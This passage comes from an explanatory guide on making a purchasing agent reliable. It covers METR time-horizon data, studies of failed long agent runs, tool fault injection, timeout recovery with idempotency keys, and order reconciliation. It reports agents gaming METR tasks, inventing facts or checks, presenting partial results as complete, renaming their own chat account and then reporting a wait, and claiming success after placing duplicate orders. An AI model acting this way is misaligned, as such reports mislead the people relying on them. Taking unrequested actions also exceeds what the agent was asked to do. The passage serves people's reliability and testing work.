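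The trend in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in that set were that long. The new set adds longer tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

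Cheating makes some results even less certain. Metavert gives three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some of METR's tasks: 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. METR considers none of them robust. A purchasing agent could similarly appear to succeed by recording an order it never placed.

These lengths also apply mainly to software tasks with clear goals that a program can score. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Deciding whether a late delivery justifies a more expensive supplier also requires judgment, because it may not have a right answer the way choosing a seal from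 a catalogue does.

### Why a 50% horizon says little about 99%

An agent with a horizon of one working week sounds more than capable of a half-hour purchase. How often it would fail depends on the shape of the curve, as a calculation with a horizon of 40 hours shows:

| Required success rate | Longest task if the failure rate is constant | Longest task if $k=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
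| 80% | 13 hours | 6 hours |
| 90% | 6 hours | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| 99% | 35 minutes | 2 minutes |

An order that takes a person half an hour would fail about once in 116 attempts under the constant rate, but once in 20 under the other curve. Both curves have the same 50% horizon, but the manager might accept only the lower failure rate for unsupervised purchases.

Better curve fitting will not soon establish how reliability falls with task length. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, yet Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. Hamilton (2026) objects that METR's curve makes the error rate fall to zero as tasks get shorter, when even the best systems retain some random error. If one run in 50 fails for a reason unrelated to length, such as a crashed browser, the agent cannot reach 99% reliability on even the shortest task.

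METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faults in the tasks. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its setup, even a perfect agent will score only 99%.

A horizon also doesn't show whether an agent gets mixed results on the same task or reliably completes some tasks and reliably fails others. METR found that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The company's own order could belong to any of these groups, so the manager will learn more from repeated runs on it than from any published horizon.

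### Where long runs go wrong

A success curve also doesn't show what to fix. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems working on questions or programming tasks. For each run, they had the language model Claude read the entire record and identify the earliest error that led to the failure.

That error came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The agents then carried it through another two thirds of the run before it showed in the result. In 42% of runs, the error was that an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or the result of a check it never performed.

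In 68 of the 95 runs, or 72%, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, an agent had the evidence in front of it and did not act on it. Usually no agent mentioned the evidence, but in 19 runs one acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent checking the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

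A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, and agents often responded by making a new plan. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so it got stuck again in a slightly different way.

This does not show that agents almost never recover, because the study includes only failed runs and so leaves out any in which an agent caught its mistake and succeeded. Agents may also often ignore evidence in successful runs, and ignored evidence is easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed. Wang and colleagues report no systematic human check of the annotations, but some outside evidence supports them. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and the model's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of these. The researchers checked by hand the 11 runs in which the model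 placed the error later than people had.

In the Toolathlon runs, Lee found no reliable difference between successful and failed attempts until about three quarters of the way through. This result and the finding that errors come early seem to conflict, but they could both be true of the same run because Lee compared only which tools the agents used. An agent that reads the wrong part number at step 3 will go on to call the same tools as one that reads the right number. In that case, a monitor that watches only tool names would detect the failure too late.

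Saving the agent's state at intervals and going back after a failure helps only in some cases. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. Almost none of the runs changed anything in an outside system. Recovering from a purchasing error would be harder still, because restoring the agent does not cancel an order.

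Wang and colleagues also describe a run from another benchmark, set in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then download it and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and instead of looking up Alex Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing downloaded and the account still under the wrong name.

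Counting errors per step would badly misrepresent this run. Of the agent's 98 actions, only the new account name and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. Those two actions led to the long wait, during which no single turn looked like a mistake. A purchasing agent could fail in the same way if it sent a request for a quote to the wrong address on Tuesday and was still waiting for a reply on Friday.

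### What a principal can do

Shorter runs are useful mainly because they allow checks in between. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, 100 steps without checks all succeed 37% of the time, whether the agent does them in one run or in ten runs of ten. If an accurate check follows each run of ten and the agent may repeat a failed run once, each run succeeds 99.1% of the time, and the whole task 91% of the time. If the check comes only at the end and the agent may repeat the entire task once, the success rate is 60%, and the agent does more work on average. These figures assume that a second attempt fails independently of the first, which will not be true if the instruction is misleading.

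For the pump seals, the first run could find the part number and current stock, the second could collect quotes, and the third could prepare the order. Each run would start with a fresh prompt containing the manager's instruction and the results that have passed a check. This keeps old mistakes out of the context, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing history helped models that don't reason before answering. The handover should also include the agent's reasons for rejecting a supplier, so that a later run doesn't go back to the same one. If the manager needs thirty different parts, the agent can handle each in its own run, because the orders don't depend on one another.

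The checks should compare the agent's beliefs with the outside systems at fixed points. After the first run, ordinary software can look up the part number in the pump's parts list and the stock level in the warehouse system. After the second, it can confirm that every quote comes from an approved supplier's message and that the total includes freight. Wang and colleagues judged that rechecking beliefs in this way would have addressed the error in 43% of their failed runs, and that a rule against storing any fact without its source would have addressed it in 38%, including most of the cases of invented facts. The check just before the order is still the most important.

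The harness should also end the run and tell the manager if nothing has changed for ten turns or a supplier has not replied by Thursday morning. This would have avoided most of the 81 turns of waiting, but it would not have stopped the agent from renaming the account. Preventing that required a limit on what the agent could change.

Finally, someone other than the agent should read the evidence. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reader could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, more than any other control they considered. They did not rerun the tasks with such a reader, so the real share may be much lower. The reader can be a person or a second model, but must have the original instruction, the catalogue page and the supplier's quote. A reader with only the agent's summary, "40 seals, approved supplier, $4,840", could not tell that the quote adds $190 for freight.

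## Testing whether an agent notices failed and wrong tool results

An independent reader can check the pump-seal order against the supplier's quote and the catalogue page, but the tools that supply these sometimes fail. Suppose 40 seals arrived yesterday and the stock system still returns last week's count of three. The agent will order another 40, and a reader who sees the same count will approve the order. The company therefore needs to test what the agent does when a tool returns an error, an incomplete result or a wrong one.

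### Kinds of tool fault

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) distinguishes loud tool failures, which return an explicit error, from quiet ones, which return a plausible but wrong result.

| What the agent sees | Example in the pump-seal order | Loud or quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The stock system replies "access denied" | Loud |
| Delay | A price arrives after two minutes, when the quote has almost expired | Quiet, unless the harness reports the delay |
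| Silence | A supplier's system never replies | Loud once the harness stops waiting and reports a timeout |
| Partial result | The catalogue lists two of the five approved suppliers | Quiet |
| Stale value | The stock count is a week old | Quiet |
| Wrong value | The catalogue shows the price of a different seal | Quiet |

Faults also differ in how long they last. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, distinguish transient faults, which clear up by themselves, from intermittent ones, which come and go, and permanent ones, which last until someone repairs them. A second attempt will usually get past a dropped connection, but an expired password will block every attempt. Repeating the call can mislead the agent when the fault is quiet. If the stock system keeps reading an old copy of its data, it will return three seals again, and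 the agent may take this as confirmation.

To find out which faults are common, Iannillo and colleagues collected bug reports and similar discussions from 1,774 open-source projects that connect tools to agents. A language model classified 14,829 of them as failures. About 70% were explicit errors and 85% were permanent. The 85% figure is probably higher than the share in everyday use, because few people file a bug report about a connection that dropped once. The company's own error logs would show a more realistic mix of explicit errors, but they would miss faults that don't produce an error message.

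### How fault injection works

Fault injection means causing faults on purpose in a test. The tester puts a small program between the agent and its tools, where it can change what the agent receives without changing the agent or the tools. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, present an open-source workbench that uses up to three runs:

1. The agent does the task with working tools, and the program saves every reply.
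2. The agent does the task again. The program intercepts each call and returns the saved reply, except at one chosen point, where it returns an altered one. For the pump seals, it could change the first stock count from 43 to 3.
3. The developer adds a possible fix, such as an automatic retry, and repeats the run with exactly the same fault.

If the agent makes a call in the second run that it didn't make in the first, the program has no saved reply and forwards the call to the real tool, so the order tool must point to a test copy throughout.

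The tester should fix the schedule of faults in advance, for example by altering the first stock query in every run, so that different agents meet the same fault. Iannillo and colleagues instead draw faults at random from a seeded sequence, which lets them reuse a schedule. The program should also log which faults occurred. Kraishan removed a tool in some trials, but in 29% of these the agent never tried to use it. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) cut some replies short, but in 84 of 307 runs this changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row. A tester who counts such runs as cases where the agent handled a fault will overestimate the agent.

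Because runs differ anyway, the company should run the task many times with the fault and many times without it.

### How often agents notice

Kraishan tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as travel booking and share trading, for a total of 1,920 trials. Each faulted trial contained one fault, after which tool calls worked normally. Three kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth kind was quiet and altered the content of a normal-looking reply, for example by changing a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. A language model that was not told which trials contained faults then read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the reply as a problem.

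| Reply from the tool | Trials in which the agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | 91.3% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 58.8% |
| Correct result | 26.8% |

The last row shows that agents often reported problems when nothing was wrong, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that coincided with a fault. If agents raise false alarms at the same rate when a value is wrong, they caught only about 44% of the wrong values, compared with 88% of the explicit errors.

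Agents noticed the three faults that produced error messages almost equally often, even though a timeout calls for another attempt and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content of a reply. An agent could therefore easily miss a wrong price. If the catalogue listed the $121 seal at $73, the agent might not question the price, since it would put the order well under the limit.

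These percentages depend on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong value but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. The judge agreed with a human reader on only 86% of the 92 trials that both labeled. These errors are unlikely to explain the 32-point gap between loud and quiet faults.

### Scoring recovery when clean runs differ

Kraishan also measured whether agents recovered from the fault. A run counted as recovered if it left the test system in exactly the same state as a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. More than a third of runs would therefore count as not recovered even if the fault had no effect.

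| Condition | Runs that matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|
| No fault | 63.3% |
| Wrong value | 60.4% |
| Timeout | 59.6% |
| Renamed parameter | 59.2% |
| Missing tool | 39.9% |

The timeout changed the result by less than four points from the 63.3% baseline, which could be due to chance. A tester who expected every run to match would instead blame the timeout for the mismatch in about 40% of runs. Only the missing tool clearly made the results worse.

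The company would have the same problem if its agent chose at random between two equally priced approved suppliers. About half of its clean runs would use each supplier, so a different supplier in a faulted run would not mean that the run had failed. It is better to check each order against a definition of success that the company wrote in advance, then compare the success rates with and without the fault.

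The small effect of wrong values in Kraishan's table may not hold for purchasing agents. In Kraishan's tasks, a wrong value often affected only what the agent told the user, which the comparison of final states did not count. A purchasing agent acts on the price and the stock count, so an error in either is more likely to change the order.

### When a partial answer looks complete

Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and web services. In 2,100 runs with tool faults, they compared the agent's final answer with the known correct one. The agents were right in 45.6% of these runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, for instance by reporting that the data was unavailable, and in 17.3% they stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

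Agents gave false answers most often after partial results, in 38.3% of runs, compared with 15.3% of runs in which the system denied them access. In one case, an agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the revenue "across all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

Kaynar and colleagues checked that the content of the tool's reply was responsible for the false answers by changing only that content and keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it returned a plain statement that the data was unavailable. In 91% of the runs with partial or malformed data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

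A purchasing agent could make this mistake without inventing anything. If the catalogue returned only two of the five approved suppliers, the agent could compare both quotes correctly and report that it had chosen the cheapest approved supplier.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families and found that the reasoning models treated faulty replies as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often. They changed their next action more often, but recovered about equally often. But Kaynar and colleagues found that agents gave more false answers when they had to act without writing out their reasoning (25.6% compared with 17.3%). Kraishan compared different models, while Kaynar and colleagues compared the same model with and without written reasoning. Writing out its reasoning may well help a given agent, but a company should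 not assume that a reasoning model will be more likely to notice bad data.

### Why some tests find collapse and others find almost no effect

Two other studies seem to disagree about how much injected faults hurt performance. Iannillo and colleagues ran two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses on 25 tasks. They set up 450 of their 1,350 runs to inject faults, though no fault occurred in 55 of these. A grading model scored task completion at an average of 8.08 out of 10 without fault injection and 3.23 with it. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, although the data could not rule out a modest difference in either direction. Rabanser and colleagues, however, found that most of their 15 models did almost as well with injected faults as without them.

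Much of the difference comes from how long the faults lasted. Once Iannillo and colleagues' program selected a permanent fault, it applied that fault to every later call to every tool. Permanent faults made up 99.5% of the faults that occurred, and they usually began with the first call. An agent that got an "access denied" fault could therefore use no tools for the rest of the run. Even the quiet faults replaced about a third of the words in every reply, which is much easier to notice than one outdated stock count.

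Rabanser and colleagues scheduled a fault on 20% of calls, but their published code shows that the injection program itself then retried up to three times before the agent saw anything. These retries succeeded with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The chance that a fault reached the agent was therefore

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about one call in 48. In a run of 20 calls, the agent had only about a one in three chance of seeing any fault. If it did see one, it could call the tool again and would almost certainly succeed. Nine out of ten faults were explicit errors, so agents rarely had to notice a quiet one.

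| Study | Faults that reached the agent | Duration | Models | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly explicit errors, on about 2% of calls | One call | 15, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Success rate with faults divided by success rate without them, capped at 1 |
| Iannillo and colleagues | Mostly explicit errors and garbled replies | Usually the whole run | Two open-weight models | Another model's score out of 10 |
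| Kraishan | One explicit error or one wrong value | One call | Six, including Claude Haiku 4.5 | Whether the agent treated the reply as a problem, and the final state |

A test's scoring can also reward behaviour that a company would not want. In Iannillo and colleagues' test, one agent scored zero after reporting that it could not use a map search and offering to try another approach. Another agent converted units from memory without calling any tool and scored 9.3 for task completion. A company would want a purchasing agent to admit that it cannot reach the catalogue rather than recall a price from its training data.

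The two studies suggest that strong models cope well with brief, explicit errors, and that weaker ones fail when every tool is down for a long time. The company can handle both cases with ordinary software that retries a few times and then calls a person. Its tests of the agent should concentrate on cases where a tool returns a wrong value that determines the order, without any error message. There is little evidence on how the newest models handle these cases, because the studies by Kraishan and by Kaynar and colleagues tested mostly small or mid-sized models.

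### How the agent learns of an error

Even an explicit error message helps only if the agent responds correctly. The agent should retry a read-only call after a dropped connection, correct the call if the error names a missing field, and stop if it lacks permission. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that the response depends heavily on where the error appears in the conversation.

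An error normally appears in the tool's reply. When that error was temporary, the right response was to repeat the call, but five of the first six models did so in at most 37% of cases. These five nearly always responded correctly when Woo and colleagues removed the failed call from the history and described the error in the user's message instead. But with this change the sixth, Llama 3.1 8B, kept calling the tool after errors that no retry could fix. Adding "Do not call any tool again" did not stop the model in any of 60 cases, whereas a new message after the failed exchange stopped it in 59 of 60.

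The best general method was to keep the failed call in the history and add a message describing the error and what to do next. On one set of tasks with explicit errors, this raised the success rate by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On Kraishan's tasks, it made no measurable difference. In a small test where a data service refused access to a coding agent, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs with the added message. Without the message, it sometimes made up a result file, and it did so in half of the runs with the larger of the two models tested.

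Woo and colleagues' software inferred the type of error from its wording, and gave the right advice for only 30% of the explicit errors in the first set of tasks. A version given the exact type had a success rate another 17 to 19 percentage points higher. The best source of this information is usually the tool itself. If a supplier's system rejects a request, the reply "quote expired, request a new one" is much more useful to an agent than "error 400".

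### What the company should build

Telling the agent to be careful is the simplest remedy, but it does little against quiet faults. Kraishan told two Claude models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 59.6% of quiet faults with this instruction and 60.6% without it. Kaynar and colleagues told their agents to report missing data and never to invent a value. False answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly because agents responded better to explicit errors. With partial results, false answers rose slightly, from 38% to 40%. An agent that mistakes a list of two suppliers for the full list has no reason to report missing data.

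The company should therefore label faults before they reach the agent. The Model Context Protocol already has a flag that marks a tool result as failed. The harness should set this flag whenever a call fails, and add what went wrong and whether retrying could help. It should also report a timeout when a tool doesn't respond, and treat an empty reply as missing data until something confirms that the answer is "none".

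Old values need a timestamp that shows when the data was last updated, because the time of the query would make a week-old count look fresh. But agents don't reliably act on dates. In one AgentCheck scenario, a tool answered a question about India's current population with the 2011 census figure and included the year, yet three of five agents presented the figure as current. In a *TRAP* (2026) test, an agent used a very old result in all ten trials when it could not see the result's age, and in six of ten when it could. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that they often failed to account for elapsed time when deciding whether to call a tool again.

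The harness should therefore enforce the age limit itself. The test system in *ChurnBench* (2026) keeps a list of maximum ages outside the prompt: seven days for prices, one day for users' status, and no storage for live figures. For the pump seals, the harness could require a stock count from the same day and a quote that is still valid. If a value is too old, the harness returns an error instead, because agents are much better at noticing an error than an outdated value that looks normal.

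Important values also need a check against a second source. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that used both code and a stronger model. Among other checks, it looked for the answer's figures in the tool results and recalculated totals. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and false ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the tool results were partial, however, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total calculated from half the rows still matches those rows. To catch a partial supplier list, the company has to compare it with its own register of approved suppliers. It can compare the price with the last invoice, and the stock count with recent deliveries.

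Retries need limits that depend on the fault. In AgentCheck, an automatic retry raised the weakest agent's passes on timeout scenarios from three of ten to all ten. On stale data, the agent passed four of ten scenarios without the retry and three with it. When Mazumder and Lia combined all their fixes, the agent passed only six of the ten timeout scenarios, so the company should test its fixes together as well as separately. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compared recovery methods in a simulation that allowed only one recovery attempt per task. Agents succeeded on 94.0% of tasks when the recovery method was chosen to suit the fault, compared with 85.3% when the call was repeated.

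For the pump seals, the harness could retry a catalogue search twice after a timeout, then try another source or tell the manager. After "access denied", it should not retry. These limits suit calls that only read information. A timeout from the order tool needs a different rule, because the supplier may already have accepted the order.

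## Recovering from a timeout without repeating or losing an action

Suppose the agent submits an order for 40 seals at $4,950 including freight, and the supplier's system has not replied after 30 seconds. The network may have lost the request, the supplier may still be processing it, or the supplier may have accepted the order and the reply was lost. The harness reports the same timeout in all three cases, so even an agent that notices the timeout cannot tell whether the company has bought the seals.

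Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on simulated services such as billing and email. In some pairs of tests, the agent saw the same timeout, but the request had taken effect in only one of them. The agents' next action matched in 87% of these pairs. It matched in 82% when they faced the same situation twice, so they evidently couldn't tell from the timeout whether the request had taken effect.

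If the company makes 1,000 order calls and gets no reply to 2% of them, it won't know whether 20 orders took effect. Suppose 60% of them did, so 12 orders exist and 8 do not. Any rule that treats all 20 alike will then get some of them wrong. An agent that always retries will place 12 duplicate orders, worth $59,400 at $4,950 each. An agent that always assumes success will leave 8 orders missing, and the company may not notice until it needs the seals.

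### Why more messages cannot give certainty

The company could ask the supplier to confirm every order, but the confirmation can also get lost. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) uses the two generals problem to explain this difficulty. Two divisions of an army are camped on separate hills and will win only if they attack together. Their generals can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

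General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn". A doesn't know whether it arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. Now B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge that as well, and so on.

A short proof shows that no number of messages is enough. Suppose some plan works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it can work. The general who sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the other general must attack even if that message is lost. The plan would then work with one fewer message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number. That number can't be zero, because then B would never hear about the attack.

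The supplier must carry out the order exactly once and the company must eventually find out, but they don't have to act at the same moment. Halpern and Moses show that weaker forms of coordination, such as eventual agreement, are often possible where certainty is not. The company and supplier can achieve this by repeating messages, if some of them get through and the repeats do no harm.

### The recovery procedure

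Software engineers developed the usual remedy long before there were language model agents. For the pump seals, the harness would carry it out in five steps:

1. Before the first call, save an action record with the supplier, part, quantity, price and a unique key, and mark the order as "in progress".
2. Send the order with the key.
3. If no reply comes, ask the supplier's system what happened to the order.
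4. Correct the record to match the answer.
5. If the outcome is still unknown at a set time, stop and tell the manager.

The harness has to write the action record before it sends the order because it may crash just after sending it. If it waited for a reply before writing the record, a crash could leave the company with an order it has no record of. When the record is written first, the restarted harness finds the order marked "in progress" and has to check whether it went through.

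Step 2 uses an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving system recognize repeated copies of a request and carry it out only once. The supplier's system stores the key with the result. When a second copy arrives with the same key, the system returns the stored result instead of creating another order. In the billing service that Li modelled on the payment company Stripe, reusing a key with different details causes an error, which protects against accidental changes.

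Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, work out what each possible reaction to a timeout leads to. For the pump seals, the number of orders at the end would be:

| What the agent does after the timeout | The request failed | The order is still in progress | The order exists, but the reply got lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends it again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sends it again with a new key or none | 1 | 2 | 2 |
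| Does nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that a retry is justified only if the supplier guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no further effect, or if reliable evidence shows that the first attempt has ended without an effect and cannot take effect later. An agent that retries without that guarantee or evidence may still end up with one order, but only by luck.

The first call must carry the key, because the supplier cannot match a keyed retry to an original that had no key. Including the key from the start also protects against networks that occasionally deliver a request twice. When that happens, the agent sees an ordinary success message and has no reason to check anything. In Li's tests on four models, such double deliveries caused duplicates in 74% of cases when few services accepted keys, and in 7% when all did.

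Keys also expire, by default after 24 hours in the interface described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026). If an order times out on Friday afternoon and the harness sends it again on Monday, such a system would treat it as a new order. Once the key has expired, the harness must find out what happened to the first order before sending another. Suppliers also differ in where they expect the key. Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard place for it in web requests, but their draft was due to expire in April 2026.

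### Checking what happened

Reconciliation means checking the receiving system to find out what happened and correcting one's own record to match. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) have the software return one of three results: the action took effect, it didn't, or the evidence is inconclusive. They also require it to check every important detail. An order may exist in the supplier's system with only 20 of the 40 seals, and a check for the order number alone would wrongly count it as complete.

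After a timeout, a check that returns "order not found" is often inconclusive, because many systems take a while to show new entries. Li looked at cases where the request had gone through but the reply was lost, and the agent checked before sending the request again. Agents created duplicates in 13.4% of these cases when the service's records lagged, and in 0.8% when the records were up to date.

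Checking fails more often when the request is still in progress. The six strongest models in Li's study created duplicates in 0.5% of cases when the reply was lost, but in 56% when the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. In the delayed cases, the models checked, found nothing and sent the request again before the first one went through.

Li proves that checking can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. If the first request was lost, the agent must eventually send another to complete the task. Suppose it checks for ten minutes and then sends one. If the first request was only delayed and goes through after eleven minutes, the agent will have seen the same evidence at ten minutes, so it will also send another and repeat the action. Waiting longer doesn't fix this because the first request could take longer still, and the agent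 can't wait indefinitely because the seals are due on Friday.

Waiting works well when the delay has a short, known limit. With the 90-second delay, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got exactly one effect in 99% of cases. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour succeeded in only 84% of cases. Keys succeeded in 94% of cases under those same delays, and the tasks took 1.5 minutes on average.

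The company should also turn off automatic retries for orders without a key. Many programs that send web requests retry after a timeout without notifying the model. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of tasks completed without a duplicate from 72% to 50%, because the second request went out before the model could check anything.

Reconciliation is necessary even when an agent reports success. In 90% of the test runs in which an agent created a duplicate, it reported the task as completed. The instructions had told these agents to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that an immediate check could have resolved.

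If the outcome stays unknown, the manager should get the action record, the time of the timeout and the results of every check. The harness shouldn't imply to the model that the problem is under control. In one test, the harness told GPT-6 Sol that it would check before allowing any repeat, although it could detect a request in progress no better than the model could. When requests were still in progress, the model asked a human operator for help in 3% of cases with this message, compared with 12% without it, and duplicates rose from 50% to 71%.

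### Why the model must not rewrite the order

Ordinary software can keep a copy of a failed request and resend it unchanged. In most agents, the harness passes the error to the model, which writes a new request. The first request might be for "40 pump seals, PS-112" and the second for "PS-112 seal, quantity 40, urgent". The model might also change the quantity to 44 to allow for spares. Wang and colleagues, who studied the 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, point out that a key derived from the original request may not match the new request.

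Some systems do derive the key from the request. Mansoor and colleagues compute it by hashing, which turns text into a short code that changes completely if a single character changes. Their hash covers the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and the current time period. If the model rewords the order when it retries, or resends the same order in the next time period, the key changes and the supplier treats the retry as a new purchase. But if another pump breaks in the same period and the company needs 40 more seals, the second order will have the same key and the supplier will ignore it.

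*Agent-First Tool API* instead computes the key from a few chosen fields, so changes to the other fields don't affect it. But the company then has to decide which fields identify a purchase. If quantity is one of them, a retry for 44 seals counts as a new order, but if it isn't, a genuine second order that day returns the result of the first.

The harness should therefore fix the key and the content of the order before the first attempt. It can generate a random key for each purchase the company intends to make, save it with the exact text of the order, and resend both unchanged after a timeout without involving the model. If the model submits a changed order, or an order to a different supplier, the harness should hold it until it has confirmed what happened to the original. Switching suppliers requires the same precaution because supplier B has no record of the key that the agent sent to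 supplier A.

Test results support keeping keys away from the model. When Li made keys available for every action, agents used them in 98% of the runs with faults, and duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. When requests were slow, none of the 432 retries with the original key created a duplicate. Of another 56 retries, where the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, 68% led to duplicates. Two agents retried with a new key they had made up, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both created a duplicate.

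Liu and colleagues found that a misleading label can keep a model from choosing a safe retry. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and the rules for using it, and it chose the safe retry in all 40 tests. When they added an invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key", it chose the safe retry in only 10 of 40. It used the wrong key in 11 and left the outcome unresolved in the other 19. When they labeled the invalid key "Alternative key string" instead, it chose the safe retry in 39 of 40. Two other GPT-5.6 models were right every time, but a company can avoid depending on the choice of model by having the harness supply the key.

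### Agents that forget they have already paid

After a crash, many agent frameworks restore the agent from a saved state. This does not undo orders or payments the agent has already made, and *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the restored agent may repeat them. In the paper's example, an agent sends Bob $500 with a unique reference and then crashes. The framework restores it to a point before the payment, so it has no record of paying. It pays again, but the model generates a new reference, so the bank treats the payment as a separate transaction and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

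Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated references. All ten agents that were restored paid twice, and none of the ten that ran without a restore did. The test was small and used only one model, but they also found user reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including emails sent twice and repeated charges. A dishonest payee who runs one of the agent's tools could cause the crash on purpose.

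A restored agent can also reuse an approval. If a manager approves one order with a single-use code, restoring the agent to the moment just after the approval gives it the code back. In both of Zheng and colleagues' attempts, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept a list of used codes rejected the repeats.

Zheng and colleagues propose logging every irreversible action outside the agent. After a restore, a second model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the harness returns the saved reply instead of repeating the action. They have not built this system, and the second model could misjudge whether two orders are the same. A company that keeps its action records outside the agent's saved state can use a simpler rule. The harness looks up the manager's original request, finds the order that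 already belongs to it, and blocks a second one.

Few systems address the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their state over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it covered provided any way to roll an agent back.

### What a cancellation cannot undo

If the company ends up with two orders, it can try to cancel one. Engineers call this compensation. It's a new action that tries to offset the first, so it may cost money or fail. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a travel budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel but cannot get a refund for the flight.

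Compensation also cannot reverse what other people did in the meantime. The supplier may have turned away another customer to keep 40 seals for the company, and that customer may have bought elsewhere. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the only remedy is to control when outsiders see an action. For example, the agent could ask the supplier to reserve the seals until 5 p.m. and confirm the order only after every check has passed. If the agent doesn't confirm by then, the reservation expires and the company owes nothing.

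An agent should not cancel an order before it knows whether the order exists. If it refunds a payment that never went through, it gives money away. If it cancels an order that the supplier's system has not yet recorded, the system may find nothing to cancel and then accept the order a minute later. A safer cancellation would tell the system to cancel the order if it exists and refuse it if it arrives later. The cancellation can time out too, so it needs its own key and action record.

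If the agent splits an order by buying 20 seals from each of two suppliers, one purchase may succeed and the other fail, leaving the company with half of what it needs. Trofimov and Novikov explain that the agent can guarantee that both purchases go through or neither does only if both suppliers let it prepare an order first and commit to it later.

### How the safeguards perform together

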